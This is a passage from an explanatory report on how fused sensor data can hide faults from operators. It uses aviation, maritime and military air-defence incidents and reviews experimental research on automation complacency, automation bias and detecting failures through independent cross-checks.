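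The crew saw a low-airspeed message and a slip indicator fully to the right. On the speed scale, the aircraft appeared to be close to both its maximum speed and its stall speed. The displayed pitch and roll were correct, as were the standby instruments, and the flight recorder data suggest that the airspeed and altitude were also correct. The pilots could not know that only the accelerations were wrong, and the ATSB found that the pilots were not sure which indications to believe.

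The crew also had no checklist for unreliable airspeed. Boeing's other types had one, which listed simultaneous overspeed and stall warnings as evidence of the problem. Boeing had not written one for the 777 because the motion unit's redundancy was supposed to make such a malfunction impossible. It added the checklist in December 2006.

The captain disconnected the autopilot within about 20 seconds and lowered the nose, but the automatic throttle remained armed and came back on by itself, which made the recovery harder. The crew asked air traffic control to confirm the aircraft's speed and altitude. The speed was a good independent reference because controllers measure it by radar, but the altitude was probably a weaker one because they normally receive it from the aircraft's own equipment.

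The crew noticed the upset but did not find its cause. Over the next 20 minutes or so, they engaged an autopilot five more times, and each time its pitch control failed or the aircraft pitched or banked unexpectedly. They then flew by hand and landed at Perth 35 minutes after the upset began. The cause was found only when the manufacturer examined the unit in a laboratory.

*The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* (Johnson and Holloway, 2007) treats the incident as a case of "failure masking". But combining sensor data also made the first pitching movement less severe, because the flight control computer compared the accelerations with those from a separate backup unit and used a middle value for some of them. Boeing had kept this comparison even though tests during development had suggested it was unnecessary.

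### Two Airbus flights with frozen sensors

The two Airbus cases involve the angle of attack, the wing's angle to the airflow. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls. The A320 and its longer version, the A321, each have three angle-of-attack sensors, and each sensor has a small vane that turns in the airflow. In normal operation, the flight control computers stop the pilots from raising the nose so far that the aircraft stalls. On both flights, two vanes froze at similar angles and the third kept working.

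**XL Airways Germany 888T, 2008.** This A320 was on a systems check flight before being returned to its owner, Air New Zealand. Angle-of-attack vanes 1 and 2 stuck in level flight at about 32,000 feet and stayed in that position until the end of the flight, according to the French accident investigation bureau (BEA) in *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*. Rinse water had frozen inside the vanes, so the computers kept using an angle of attack typical of cruising flight, however far the nose rose.

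The crew did not know about the blockage, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the BEA report. A frozen vane is hard to notice in steady flight, when the true angle of attack hardly changes. The fault mattered only when the crew tested the stall protection by slowing the aircraft and waiting for the computers to intervene. They began this test at 3,000 feet, according to *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008*, an online summary of the investigation.

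Nobody had noticed the frozen vanes, and the most useful cue was in the crew's written test programme. It gave speeds for the check, and a protection that had not acted by those speeds was not working. The BEA found that the crew did not take these speeds into account and so did not stop before the stall, according to a statement of cause quoted by joeyb747 in the forum thread *Air New Zealand A320 impacted Mediterranean Sea near Perpignan, 2008*. The crew lost control, and all seven people aboard died.

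*Hands across the sea* (2011), a paper by BEA investigators, describes the crew as demonstrating the protection rather than checking it. A check has to allow for the protection not working, but people giving a demonstration expect it to work. The crew were also improvising the procedure, and AIN reports that the BEA found the resulting workload kept them from seeing that the sensors had jammed.

Lufthansa flight 1829, an A321 with 109 people aboard, took off from Bilbao in rain on 5 November 2014. About eight minutes later, angle-of-attack vanes 1 and 2 froze at positions that the computers converted to 4.2 and 4.6 degrees, according to an interim report by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU, 2015). The vanes' manufacturer later examined all three with the BFU present and found no damage or contamination that would explain the blockage.

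The faster the aircraft flies, the smaller the angle of attack at which its stall protection acts. As the A321 accelerated in the climb, this limit fell to 4.2 degrees, slightly below the angle the computers were calculating from the frozen vanes. In the computers' data, the aircraft therefore appeared close to a stall, although it was flying normally.

The third vane could not correct this because the computers used only the first two data units in the calculation as long as both were available. About a minute after the upset began, the computers rejected the third unit altogether.

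The pilots saw the warning band on the speed scale rising unusually fast. The co-pilot reduced the rate of climb and then disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose. As soon as the autopilot was off, the protection activated and pushed the nose down further. The co-pilot pulled back on the sidestick, but the aircraft kept descending at up to 4,000 feet a minute. The captain took over after about 45 seconds, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet. To stay level, he had to hold the stick more than halfway back.

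The crew noticed the problem at once, but it took them 55 minutes to find a remedy. They confirmed the airspeed by checking the pitch and engine power against a table. Their handbook had no procedure for the situation, and resetting two computers changed nothing. The one relevant fault message, "AOA3", pointed to the sensor that was working.

Lufthansa's technicians on the ground suggested by text message that the crew look up the separate angle readings and, if necessary, switch off unit 3. The crew switched it off at 08:36, but the computers had already rejected that unit, so nothing changed and the crew switched it on again. At 08:52 the technicians wrote that, judging by the readings, sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen, and proposed switching off both their units. Five minutes later they added that switching off unit 2 alone might be enough. The crew did this at 08:59, which turned off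 the stall protection, and the captain no longer had to pull. The aircraft landed safely 50 minutes later.

**Why one crew recovered.** The most important difference was probably height. The Lufthansa aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the captain levelled off, more than the XL Airways aircraft had beneath it when its test began. The Lufthansa fault was also easier to notice, because a protection pushed the nose down against the pilot's wishes. On the XL Airways flight, the only sign was that the protection did not act, and to notice that, the crew would have had to know exactly when to expect it.

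The Lufthansa crew also had time, and help from technicians who were not busy flying the aircraft. The technicians worked from the three separate angle readings, which the aircraft had sent automatically at 08:11. Even so, they took about 40 minutes to identify the frozen pair, and they first suggested switching off the good unit. A pilot alone with less time might well have accepted the message that listed the third sensor as faulty.

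This does not show that one crew was more skilled than the other. The Lufthansa pilots kept enough control to level off, but they might not have managed it with a worse blockage. Airbus warned operators in December 2014 that, with two or three vanes blocked, even pulling the stick fully back might not stop the nose from dropping. Its new emergency procedure was to switch off two of the three data units, the same solution the Lufthansa crew and technicians had worked out in 55 minutes. The European Aviation Safety Agency made the procedure mandatory the day after Airbus issued it.

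### Military tracking

Air defence crews work with tracks, display symbols that combine an object's position and movement with a likely identity. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The system had misidentified both jets as enemy missiles, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

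In these cases the main failure was in identification. According to SpaceNews, a Pentagon advisory panel concluded that the identification systems had performed poorly and that the Patriot units had too much autonomy. The panel also criticized an inability to combine radar data, so part of the problem was too little fusion. In its report on the Tornado, the British defence ministry blamed a "system error", according to a press article reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

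Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes how Patriot could carry out an engagement automatically, with a human able to override it. The operators saw what looked like incoming ballistic missiles. A journalist who was with Patriot units, quoted in the same press article, recalled that some of these tracks corresponded to nothing and others to friendly aircraft. Once, a representative of Raytheon, which built the system, ran into a command post shouting at the crew not to shoot.

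Operators' best chance of noticing the error was to check where friendly aircraft were and how they were moving, but few were well prepared to do this. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

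John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's effort to improve the operators' vigilance after the shootdowns. In *Not by widgets alone*, published in Armed Forces Journal, he identifies automation bias as one of the main causes. Crews trusted the system's output without enough reason, and so in effect handed control to it. Hawley's team was careful not to blame the crews too much, because automation had turned them from controllers into supervisors, with the difficulties that Bainbridge had described. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, because the person who formally decides whether to fire follows the display.

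Hawley's reasoning fits the other evidence, but the rate of friendly shootdowns that prompted the Army's review is a rough figure. Hawley (2008) puts it at 18% of engagements in *Avoiding Friendly Fire Incidents Through Performance Assessment*, and Breaking Defense reports two friendly aircraft shot down in 11 launches. So few launches are compatible with an underlying rate from about 2% to 52%, even assuming the launches were independent trials.

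A more recent shootdown involves a similar problem, though it is less closely tied to fused data. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea. It hit one jet, whose crew ejected. According to The Washington Times (2025), the ship's system for identifying friendly aircraft had malfunctioned, and operators who had just come on watch did not know this. A friendly jet might therefore appear unidentified, and the new watch had no reason to blame a fault for the missing identification.

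The identification fault is only one part of the explanation. The Navy's investigation also concluded that the captain had low situational awareness and that the ship's command team could not help him regain it, as Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports. The Navy's summary, quoted by Seawaves, mentions a lack of integrated training as well.

### Hindsight and missing successes

Accident reports can make missed signs look obvious because they collect the few cues that mattered and leave out the many ordinary observations around them. The second officer of the *Royal Majesty* heard about odd lights during a quiet watch on a ship that seemed to be exactly on course. The NTSB allowed for this in one instance. At 20:42 a fishing boat radioed a cruise ship at the *Royal Majesty*'s true position, because its crew thought the ship was in an unusual place. The NTSB considered it reasonable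 that the second officer did not respond, since the position was about 17 miles from where he believed the ship was, the call did not sound urgent, and it was mixed in with conversation in Portuguese.

A single cue can be weak evidence of a hidden fault, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose one watch in 10,000 has a serious hidden position error. An officer fails to see an expected buoy on 90% of those watches, but also on 2% of normal ones, because of glare or a poor radar echo. When the officer doesn't see the buoy, the chance of a hidden error is only about 1 in 220. A second cue of the same strength, such as unexpected lights, raises it to about 1 in 6, and a third to about 90%, if the cues are independent. In practice they rarely are, and each person may know about only one of them. The master didn't know about the lights, and he believed his officers had seen both buoys.

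But even a 1 in 220 chance that a ship with 1,509 people aboard is off course near dangerous shoals is reason enough to walk to the chart room and read the Loran-C. The NTSB's main criticism of the second officer therefore doesn't depend on hindsight. He only needed to compare the GPS with another source, not conclude that it was wrong. The Lufthansa crew had a harder task because the fault message pointed to the wrong sensor.

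The *Gettysburg* investigation found that the decisions to shoot were wrong "when measured across the totality of information available" to the captain, according to an article reposted by Ubiratã Online. It also found that earlier actions and decisions, some of them beyond his control, had constrained him. The standard of judgement matters because information can be available somewhere on a ship without being in front of the person who has to decide within a minute.

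The choice of cases is also a problem, because investigators look into accidents and serious incidents, not the occasions when an officer notices a strange reading, checks it and carries on. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* had dealt with unreliable GPS signals many times by switching the autopilot to another mode, but those successes are on record only because the ship later ran aground. Most of those earlier signal problems were also easier to detect, since an alarm usually sounded.

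Faults that cause no harm are also missing from the record. The manufacturer of the 777's motion unit searched its repair history and found four other units in which two accelerometers had failed. No false output had been reported from any of them. Airlines gave the BFU data on how often angle-of-attack sensors had stuck, but they had used different methods, and the BFU had not yet worked out how likely a repeat of the Lufthansa incident was.

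The ATSB cites a Boeing article that counted more than 300 accidents and incidents involving false cockpit information between 1988 and 1999. The problem is therefore not limited to a few freak cases, but calculating how often crews detect hidden faults would also require a count of the faults they caught.

The accidents are better evidence of how combined data can mislead a crew and which cues remain when it does. The table lists both for each accident.

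| Case | How the combined data misled | Useful cue | What weakened the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Royal Majesty*, 1995 | GPS fell back to dead reckoning, and the alarm compared two positions with shared inputs | Loran-C position, missing buoy, unexpected lights | Years of reliable GPS, and a convincing map that showed the ship on track |
| Malaysia Airlines 124, 2005 | A failed accelerometer came back into use, with its data marked as valid | Standby instruments, speed from ground radar | Contradictory warnings and no checklist |
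| XL Airways 888T, 2008 | Two frozen sensors agreed, so the stall protection did not act | Speeds in the test programme | Improvised test, heavy workload and little height |
| Lufthansa 1829, 2014 | Two frozen sensors agreed, so the stall protection acted when it should not have | The three separate angle readings | A fault message that named the working sensor |
| Patriot, 2003 | The system identified friendly jets as missiles | Movements of friendly aircraft in the wider air picture | Training that concentrated on ballistic missiles |
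| USS *Gettysburg*, 2024 | A fault affected the identification of friendly aircraft | Knowledge that the identification system had malfunctioned | The new watch did not have that knowledge |

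## How reliably do people notice that automation has failed?

Experiments can measure how often people miss failures, which accident reports can't, because the researchers know how many failures they introduced. In simulators, people notice nearly every failure that quickly pushes an aircraft off its path. In the experiments below, they missed from 18% to more than 60% of subtler failures, depending on the fault, their other work and how the automation had behaved earlier. Almost all of these failures were visible on the right instrument. Hidden faults often aren't, so people probably miss even more of them.

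### Sudden and quiet failures

*Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews several decades of failure-detection experiments for MITRE, a US research organization. In one of the earliest, from 1968, Vreuls and colleagues had pilots monitor an autopilot during simulated final approaches. In some trials the autopilot slowly steered the aircraft off course, at a quarter of a degree per second, and the pilots missed 5 of 216 such failures (2%). In others the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, and the pilots missed 39 of 216 (18%).

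The pilots also took longer to notice the dead autopilot, an average of 15.7 seconds without a caution light, compared with 7.2 seconds for the drift. An airliner descending at 700 feet a minute loses about 180 feet in 15.7 seconds.

A failure that makes the aircraft drift can be noticed from the drift, but an autopilot that has stopped working gives no sign of it until the aircraft needs a correction and doesn't get one. For the same reason, the frozen sensors were easier to notice on the Lufthansa flight than on the XL Airways flight.

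In 1997, Beringer and Harris tested 24 pilots who had between 290 and 10,000 hours of flying experience. They chose faults that ranged from obvious to barely noticeable. The table gives the time pilots took to recognize or first respond to each fault, as Gawron reports it.

| Fault | Fastest pilot | Slowest pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway roll, 12 to 15 degrees per second | 1.1 seconds | 4.9 seconds |
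| Runaway pitch, nose down | 3.6 seconds | 15.8 seconds |
| Slow pitch change, 0.2 degrees per second | 0.3 seconds | 73.7 seconds |
| Slowly drifting attitude indicator | 12.7 seconds | 263 seconds |

The 0.3-second response to the slow pitch change is probably a coincidence or an error, because the nose would have moved less than a tenth of a degree by then. The slowest responses matter more for safety. One pilot took more than four minutes to notice the drifting attitude indicator, about 20 times as long as the fastest pilot.

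Of the four, that indicator's failure is the closest to a hidden fault, since the instrument itself was wrong and its reading changed smoothly. A pilot could detect the failure only by comparing the indicator with other cockpit instruments, but this was fairly easy because several of them also respond when an aircraft banks or climbs.

The size of an error also affects how quickly people notice it. Gai and Curry introduced errors into the airspeed and glide slope indicators during automatic landings, and their pilots detected larger errors sooner. The pilots also tended to notice errors in the glide slope indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is above or below its approach path, sooner than errors in the airspeed indicator. Only two pilots took part, so the difference between the instruments may not hold for pilots in general.

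### Does steering help people notice?

In 1977, Ephrath and Curry had fifteen professional pilots land a simulator with no view outside, while varying the wind and how much of the flying the autopilot did. The pilots took longer to notice a failure when it affected a task they were doing by hand, such as keeping the aircraft lined up with the runway, than when it affected a task they were only monitoring. All the failures they missed altogether affected tasks they were doing by hand.

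In a series of experiments at the University of Illinois, Wickens and Kessel found that people detected changes in a system faster and more accurately when they were steering it than when they were watching an automatic controller steer it. Participants either followed a moving target on a screen with a joystick or watched the controller do it, and pulled a trigger when the system began to respond differently to its controls.

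Wickens and Kessel at first thought that the feel of the joystick gave people an extra cue. This explanation predicted that detection would get worse when they removed the joystick's resistance, but it did not. In a later experiment that added a second task, mental arithmetic made people worse at detecting failures while they watched, and a second steering task made them worse while they steered. The researchers concluded that automation may only move the operator's workload from one kind of mental effort to another, rather than reduce it.

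William Rouse proposed an explanation in 1981 that fits both sets of results. Steering helps people notice a failure if it gives them direct cues to the failure and leaves them enough attention to use those cues; otherwise it only adds work. Following a target with a joystick is simple, and the person doing it tests the system's response with every movement, whereas landing without a view outside takes nearly all of a pilot's attention. Gawron considers Rouse's explanation very plausible, but the two research groups also used different people, tasks and failures, and no experiment in the review varies only the cues and the available attention.

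Steering by hand probably helps less with sensor faults than it did in Illinois. A ship with a false GPS position still responds normally to its rudder, so the helmsman feels nothing unusual. Steering gives a cue only when the bad data reach the controls, as they did on the Lufthansa A321, where the captain had to hold the stick back to stay level.

### Complacency in a flight simulation

Automation complacency means checking an automated system too rarely, and so missing its failures or finding them late. The best-known evidence for it comes from a flight simulation on a personal computer. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment in which 24 adults kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks by hand, while software monitored four gauges for malfunctions.

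Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. When the software detected one, a red light came on and the software corrected it within four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had moved away from the middle of its gauge. The participants knew that the software was imperfect and that they had to catch the malfunctions it missed, but the researchers told them to concentrate on the other two tasks.

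For one group, the software's reliability stayed constant. It detected 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block for half the group, and nine for the other half. For a second group, it alternated between 14 and nine. After 40 minutes, the second group was catching more than 80% of the malfunctions that the software missed, while the first group's detection rate remained low. In the last 20 minutes of the experiment, the software stopped working. The first group then improved, but still did worse than the second.

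Whether reliability was constant therefore seems to have mattered more than how high it was. The people whose software missed seven malfunctions in every block did no better than those whose software missed two. The researchers suggest that people who use automation with unchanging reliability decide early how good it is and stop revising that judgment.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) report two experiments with this simulation, involving 40 people in total. The difference in detection between constant and variable reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently whether or not the software's reliability varied, so competing work contributed to the difference.

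According to Gawron, a later summary by members of the same team reports that people caught 70% of engine malfunctions when they did the monitoring themselves, but less than 40% when software was supposed to do it. Pilots did better with the software than other participants, but still caught less than 60%.

People can still be safer with the software than without it, despite these rates. If the software detects 87.5% of malfunctions and a person catches 40% of the rest, together they catch 92.5%, well above the 70% that people caught alone. A more attentive person who catches 80% of the rest would raise the total to 97.5%. The combination is weakest when the software stops working completely, because malfunctions are then caught only at the person's rate.

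Failures in this simulation were also far more frequent than in real use, where an operator may not see one for years. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman tested people with a single failure in a half-hour session, and more people missed it when it came late than when it came early. Even one failure in half an hour is a high rate for a navigation system.

### Missed problems and wrong instructions

Automation bias means following an automated output instead of other available evidence. It can lead to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the automation did not report it, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong automated instruction. Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report for NASA.

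Eighty students did a simulated flying task that included 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone or the aircraft passing a point on the map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response, but it failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, or 41%. Students without it missed an average of 0.18, or 3%, so the events were easy to see.

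The aid also gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that it could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always accurate, but they followed an average of 3.92 of the six. Nearly a quarter followed all six. These figures do not distinguish students who failed to look at the gauges from those who looked but believed the aid.

The aid was right 94% of the time, but the students who used it estimated its reliability at about 81%. They underestimated the aid and still missed events, so too much faith in it does not fully explain the misses. They may have known that it made mistakes without adjusting how often they looked.

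Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. As in the gauge calculation, the aid improved total performance but concentrated the remaining misses in the cases that the automation got wrong, which in sensor fusion are the hidden faults.

### Where attention goes

In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias and argued that both depend on attention. When people have several tasks, they shift attention from the automated one to those they must do by hand. This fits the finding that complacency largely disappears when monitoring is the only task.

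Eye-tracking studies support the attention account. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) cites several in which people who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. Two other groups of researchers moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, but this did not remove the effect. People can apparently have a gauge in view and still not take in what it shows, as happened with the GPS screen on the *Royal Majesty*.

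The attention account works less well for a quiet watch, when the operator may have no other task to attend to. The problem may be better described as a loss of involvement, which researchers usually call being "out of the loop". An operator who no longer follows what the system is doing is slower to notice a failure, understand it or take over. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) suggest in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* that mind wandering, or thinking about something unrelated to the task, is part of the cause.

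In a simulator study, Casner and Schooler asked pilots at intervals what they were thinking about. When the pilots had no tasks to perform on the system, their minds wandered more at higher levels of automation. They did not use the time that automation freed to plan the flight ahead. The study does not prove that mind wandering causes pilots to miss failures. Gouraud and colleagues note that it is unknown whether mind wandering leads to complacency or the reverse, since people may stop paying attention because they already trust the system.

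Long waits can slow people down even if they don't miss anything. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026), 12 volunteers watched a simplified aircraft display for about 90 minutes and judged whether the autopilot's changes followed a rule. They reacted more slowly and moved their eyes around the display less when more time had passed since the last change. The longest wait was 92 seconds. Several uneventful hours could have a larger effect, but an experiment with so few people and such short waits cannot show how much larger.

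### More automation, slower recovery

If loss of involvement is a real problem, people should do worse after a failure when the automation had been doing more of the work. Onnasch and colleagues tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis, which statistically combined earlier studies. They found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse when they had to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

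*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) supports part of this pattern. In the experiment, 204 students acted as air traffic controllers for 90 minutes. For half the students, software highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether the aircraft would come too close to each other. For the other half, the software found the conflicts and resolved them by changing an aircraft's altitude. The software missed the same six of 30 conflicts in both groups.

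The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved, but the students with more automation took 12.1 seconds longer. An aircraft flying at 510 knots covers 1.7 nautical miles in that time, about a third of the five-mile separation that the students had to maintain.

The experiment also suggests that trust in automation does not have a simple effect on how people handle its failures. An earlier study from the same laboratory found that people responded more slowly to failures after their trust in the automation rose, but the new study did not reproduce that result. Across both groups, students were more likely to resolve a missed conflict when they trusted the automation more than usual, and less likely when they felt more tired or more heavily loaded than usual. An increase of one point on a ten-point workload scale reduced the odds of resolving the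 conflict by a factor of 1.75. Overload therefore seems to have been a bigger problem for these students than having too little to do.

### When is it sensible not to check?

Calling someone complacent implies that they should have checked more often. Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that researchers rarely establish how often people should check. Checking one instrument leaves less time for the others, so if a source almost never fails, the best strategy may be to check it rarely. A person who does so will sometimes miss a failure, so a miss alone does not show that the person was complacent.

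A simple calculation illustrates the argument. Suppose that an operator checks a source every T hours and that each check costs c, including the value of whatever the operator could have done instead. Faults begin at random at a rate of λ per hour. A check reveals any fault that is present, but the operator must find the fault within D hours of its start to prevent a loss L. If T is at least as long as D, the chance of checking in time is D/T, and the average cost per hour is:

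c/T + λL(1 − D/T) = λL − (λLD − c)/T

The term λLD is the average loss that one check prevents. If it is smaller than c, each check causes more loss than it prevents, so the best strategy is never to check. If it is larger, the operator should check every D hours, which is just often enough to catch every fault in time.

Suppose a fault begins once in 10,000 hours, the operator has an hour to find it, and missing it causes a delay that costs $5,000. Each check then prevents an average loss of 50 cents. If a check costs $1, the operator is right never to check, even though they will miss every fault.

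The answer changes when the loss is large, as in the $7 million grounding of the *Royal Majesty*. With the same fault rate and time limit, each check would prevent an average loss of $700. Never checking would be best only if such faults began less than once in seven million hours, or about 800 years of continuous sailing. Even if each check cost $100 because it distracted the officer from keeping a lookout, that threshold would still be about eight years.

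Moray and Inagaki's argument is therefore much stronger for laboratory participants than for ships' officers near a shoal. It also depends on what operators can reasonably know. Few have a good estimate of how often hidden faults occur, and years without a visible failure can make them seem rarer than they are.

In the gauge experiment, each malfunction lasted ten seconds, so a participant had to look about 60 times in ten minutes to be sure of catching them all. That meant 30 looks per malfunction caught when the software missed two in that time, and fewer than nine when it missed seven. The published method does not mention how heavily to weigh a missed malfunction against a mistake on the joystick task. Without that weighting, nobody can say how often the participants should have looked.

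The results are still hard to explain by costs alone. If people had looked according to how often the software failed, those with the less reliable software should have caught a larger share of its misses, but they did not. The group with changing reliability should have fallen between the two constant groups, but it did better than both. A defender of Moray and Inagaki could plausibly answer that changing reliability is a good reason to look more often, because the next block may be worse. But that argument could fit almost any result if researchers choose the costs and expectations afterwards.

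*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* sets out the costs explicitly, which is the better approach. In its model of a similar flight simulation, the best way to divide attention does not depend on the automation's reliability. The formula above gives a similar result, because the best interval is D at any fault rate high enough to make checking worthwhile. When the researchers applied their model to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, as the complacency account predicts. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

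### Is "complacency" an explanation?

In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Dekker and Hollnagel argued that words such as "complacency" give a problem a familiar name without explaining it. An investigator may say that an officer missed a warning because he was complacent, then cite the missed warning as evidence of his complacency. Merritt and colleagues also find it somewhat circular to infer complacency from an error alone.

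The NTSB's account of the *Royal Majesty* is more informative than the label because it explains why the officers' reliance on the autopilot's alarm had seemed reasonable and why it failed on this voyage.

In later work discussed in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009), Moray pointed out that the word can also assign blame. He argued that the problem often lies in the automated tool, not in the person using it. Wickens and Dixon similarly suggested that busy people may knowingly depend on an unreliable aid to save effort for other tasks.

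Alberdi and colleagues studied software that marked suspicious areas on X-ray images to help specialists screen for breast cancer. The software reduced errors by some specialists on some images but increased errors by others. They found that complacency could not explain these effects, which could occur even when the specialists said they mistrusted the software.

They suggest several possible causes. False prompts take time to rule out, which leaves less time to search the rest of the image. A specialist may also become less cautious about a borderline feature because the software has not marked it. Similarly, an officer on a ship's bridge might worry less about a missing buoy because no alarm has sounded. This officer is checking the surroundings and has noticed the right cue, but gives it too little weight.

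Defenders of the concept have good answers to part of the criticism. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens argued in 2008 that related ideas, such as trust and workload, can be measured and used to make falsifiable predictions. Eye movements provide evidence of how often people look, independent of whether they later miss a failure. In 1992, before they had their results, Parasuraman and colleagues predicted that people would miss more failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied.

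Treating complacency as a personal trait has less support. Merritt and colleagues developed a questionnaire about attitudes to monitoring and tested it on 475 people online. The answers had a correlation of −0.42 with how little people said they would monitor automation in imaginary situations, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. Both measures were self-reported, and the study did not test whether the questionnaire predicts who will miss a real failure.

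"Complacency" is a useful description of low monitoring only if someone has measured the monitoring and can compare it with a justified standard. Accident investigators seldom have either the measurement or the standard. The cause of a missed fault matters because different causes need different remedies. Telling officers to be more vigilant might help those who have stopped looking, but it will not help an officer who regularly checks two displays fed by the same receiver.

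### From visible failures to hidden faults

In most of these experiments, one careful look was enough to detect the failure because a pointer was away from the middle of its gauge or two aircraft were on converging paths. But many hidden faults leave the main display looking normal, however carefully the operator studies it. To detect these faults, the operator has to look at an independent reference, notice that it disagrees with the display and take the disagreement seriously.

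Each extra step needed to catch a hidden fault lowers the chance of success. Suppose an operator looks in time for 40% of failures, roughly the upper limit for non-pilots in the gauge experiments. If only half of those looks include an independent reference, the operator can catch at most 20% of hidden faults. If the operator then dismisses one disagreement in four as normal error, the maximum falls to 15%. The half and the one in four are invented, but any realistic values would put the result below the laboratory rate.

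A ship's crew has some advantages over the participants in the gauge experiment. The participants had ten seconds to respond, while a crew may have hours and has several people who might notice a problem. Many participants were students with nothing at stake, and the pilots who took part did better. But more time and more people help only if the checks they allow can fail for different reasons.

Officers on the *Royal Majesty* read the GPS screen about 33 times for their hourly plots between the loss of the signal and the grounding. If they had an independent 10% chance of noticing the letters "DR" each time, the chance of missing them all 33 times would have been about 3%. A single accident cannot establish the true rate, but the readings were clearly not independent, because each officer wanted the coordinates, expected them to be right and had no reason to read the rest of the screen.

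## How do operators work out that the combined picture is wrong?

Operators mostly discover a hidden fault by comparing the combined estimate with an independent reference, such as a radar distance or a camera view. They then have to decide whether the difference comes from a fault, ordinary error or their own mistake. In an experiment with simulated drones, people who had just received an attack warning decided correctly about four times in five. Without a warning the task is harder, because a single discrepancy usually has a harmless explanation.

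### What a comparison can reveal

An operator checks a displayed value by working out what an independent reference should read if the value is right, then comparing that with the actual reading. For example, a chart display may put a ship 4.0 nautical miles from a headland while the radar measures 4.6. The difference of about 1,100 m is far more than the normal errors of a radar and a GNSS receiver, so either one of them is faulty or the officer has picked the wrong headland.

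Checking a single radar distance can also miss a large error. If the displayed position is wrong by half a mile (926 m) at right angles to the line towards the headland, the distance changes only from 4 miles to √(4² + 0.5²), or 4.03 miles, a difference of 58 m. A compass bearing to the headland would be off by about 7 degrees, which is much easier to notice.

Other references have blind spots too:

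| Displayed value | Independent reference | How a wrong value can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's position on the chart | Radar distance to a charted landmark | The error lies across the line to the landmark, or the officer has the wrong landmark |
| Ship's position on the chart | Depth from the echo sounder | The sea floor is flat, or the same depth occurs in many places |
| Drone's position on the map | View from the drone's camera | The real and displayed places look alike |
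| Aircraft's airspeed | Engine power and pitch, checked against a table | The error is small, or the crew uses the wrong weight |

Depth soundings are more useful for disproving a position than for confirming it. If the sounding is 25 m where the chart shows 60 m, something is wrong, but a sounding of 60 m may match hundreds of square miles of sea. The airspeed check works because an aircraft in steady flight, at a known weight and height, needs a predictable combination of power and pitch to hold a given speed. The Lufthansa crew used this check in 2014 to establish that their airspeed was right.

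Independent references are especially useful for detecting slow errors. The Kalman filter in the earlier example missed a slow drift because it kept adjusting its own prediction. A headland's position is fixed, so the discrepancy on the radar grows with the error. An officer who can notice a 100 m difference could detect the same drift after about eight and a half minutes if it ran directly towards or away from the headland.

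Some values look like independent references but come from the suspect sensor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes an example in *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025), adapted from work by Reising and Sanderson. A tank has sensors for its level and its outflow but none for its inflow, which the software calculates:

inflow = outflow + (surface area × rate of rise in level)

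If the surface area is 2 m² and the level sensor drifts upwards by 1 cm a minute, the calculated inflow exceeds the outflow by 20 litres a minute. The operator sees a rising level and an excess inflow that seems to explain it, although the real level has not changed. A separate inflow sensor would expose the fault, because it would show that inflow equalled outflow while the level appeared to rise.

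Reising and Sanderson tested whether people could tell failed sensors from real process faults. Four groups of 11 students ran a simulated pasteurizer. Fewer than half the diagnoses were correct in every group except the one that had both the full set of sensors and a graphical display of how the values were related.

### How nuclear operators look for trouble

An independent reference helps only if operators consult it. Research in nuclear control rooms suggests that experienced operators do this more actively than someone who simply waits for an alarm. For *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant*, Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000) studied operators at two plants during normal operation. Roth explains in *Finishing the Interface Design*, a summary of the research, that both plants were in Canada and that one had an older control room with almost entirely analogue instruments.

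The researchers found that the operators' main difficulty was picking out and following up the relevant changes when many indications changed for reasons that did not matter. Spotting a faint abnormality against a quiet background was not the main problem. In what Roth calls "finishing the design", the operators made important information stand out, removed meaningless changes, created information that the designers had not provided and used the equipment as a memory aid.

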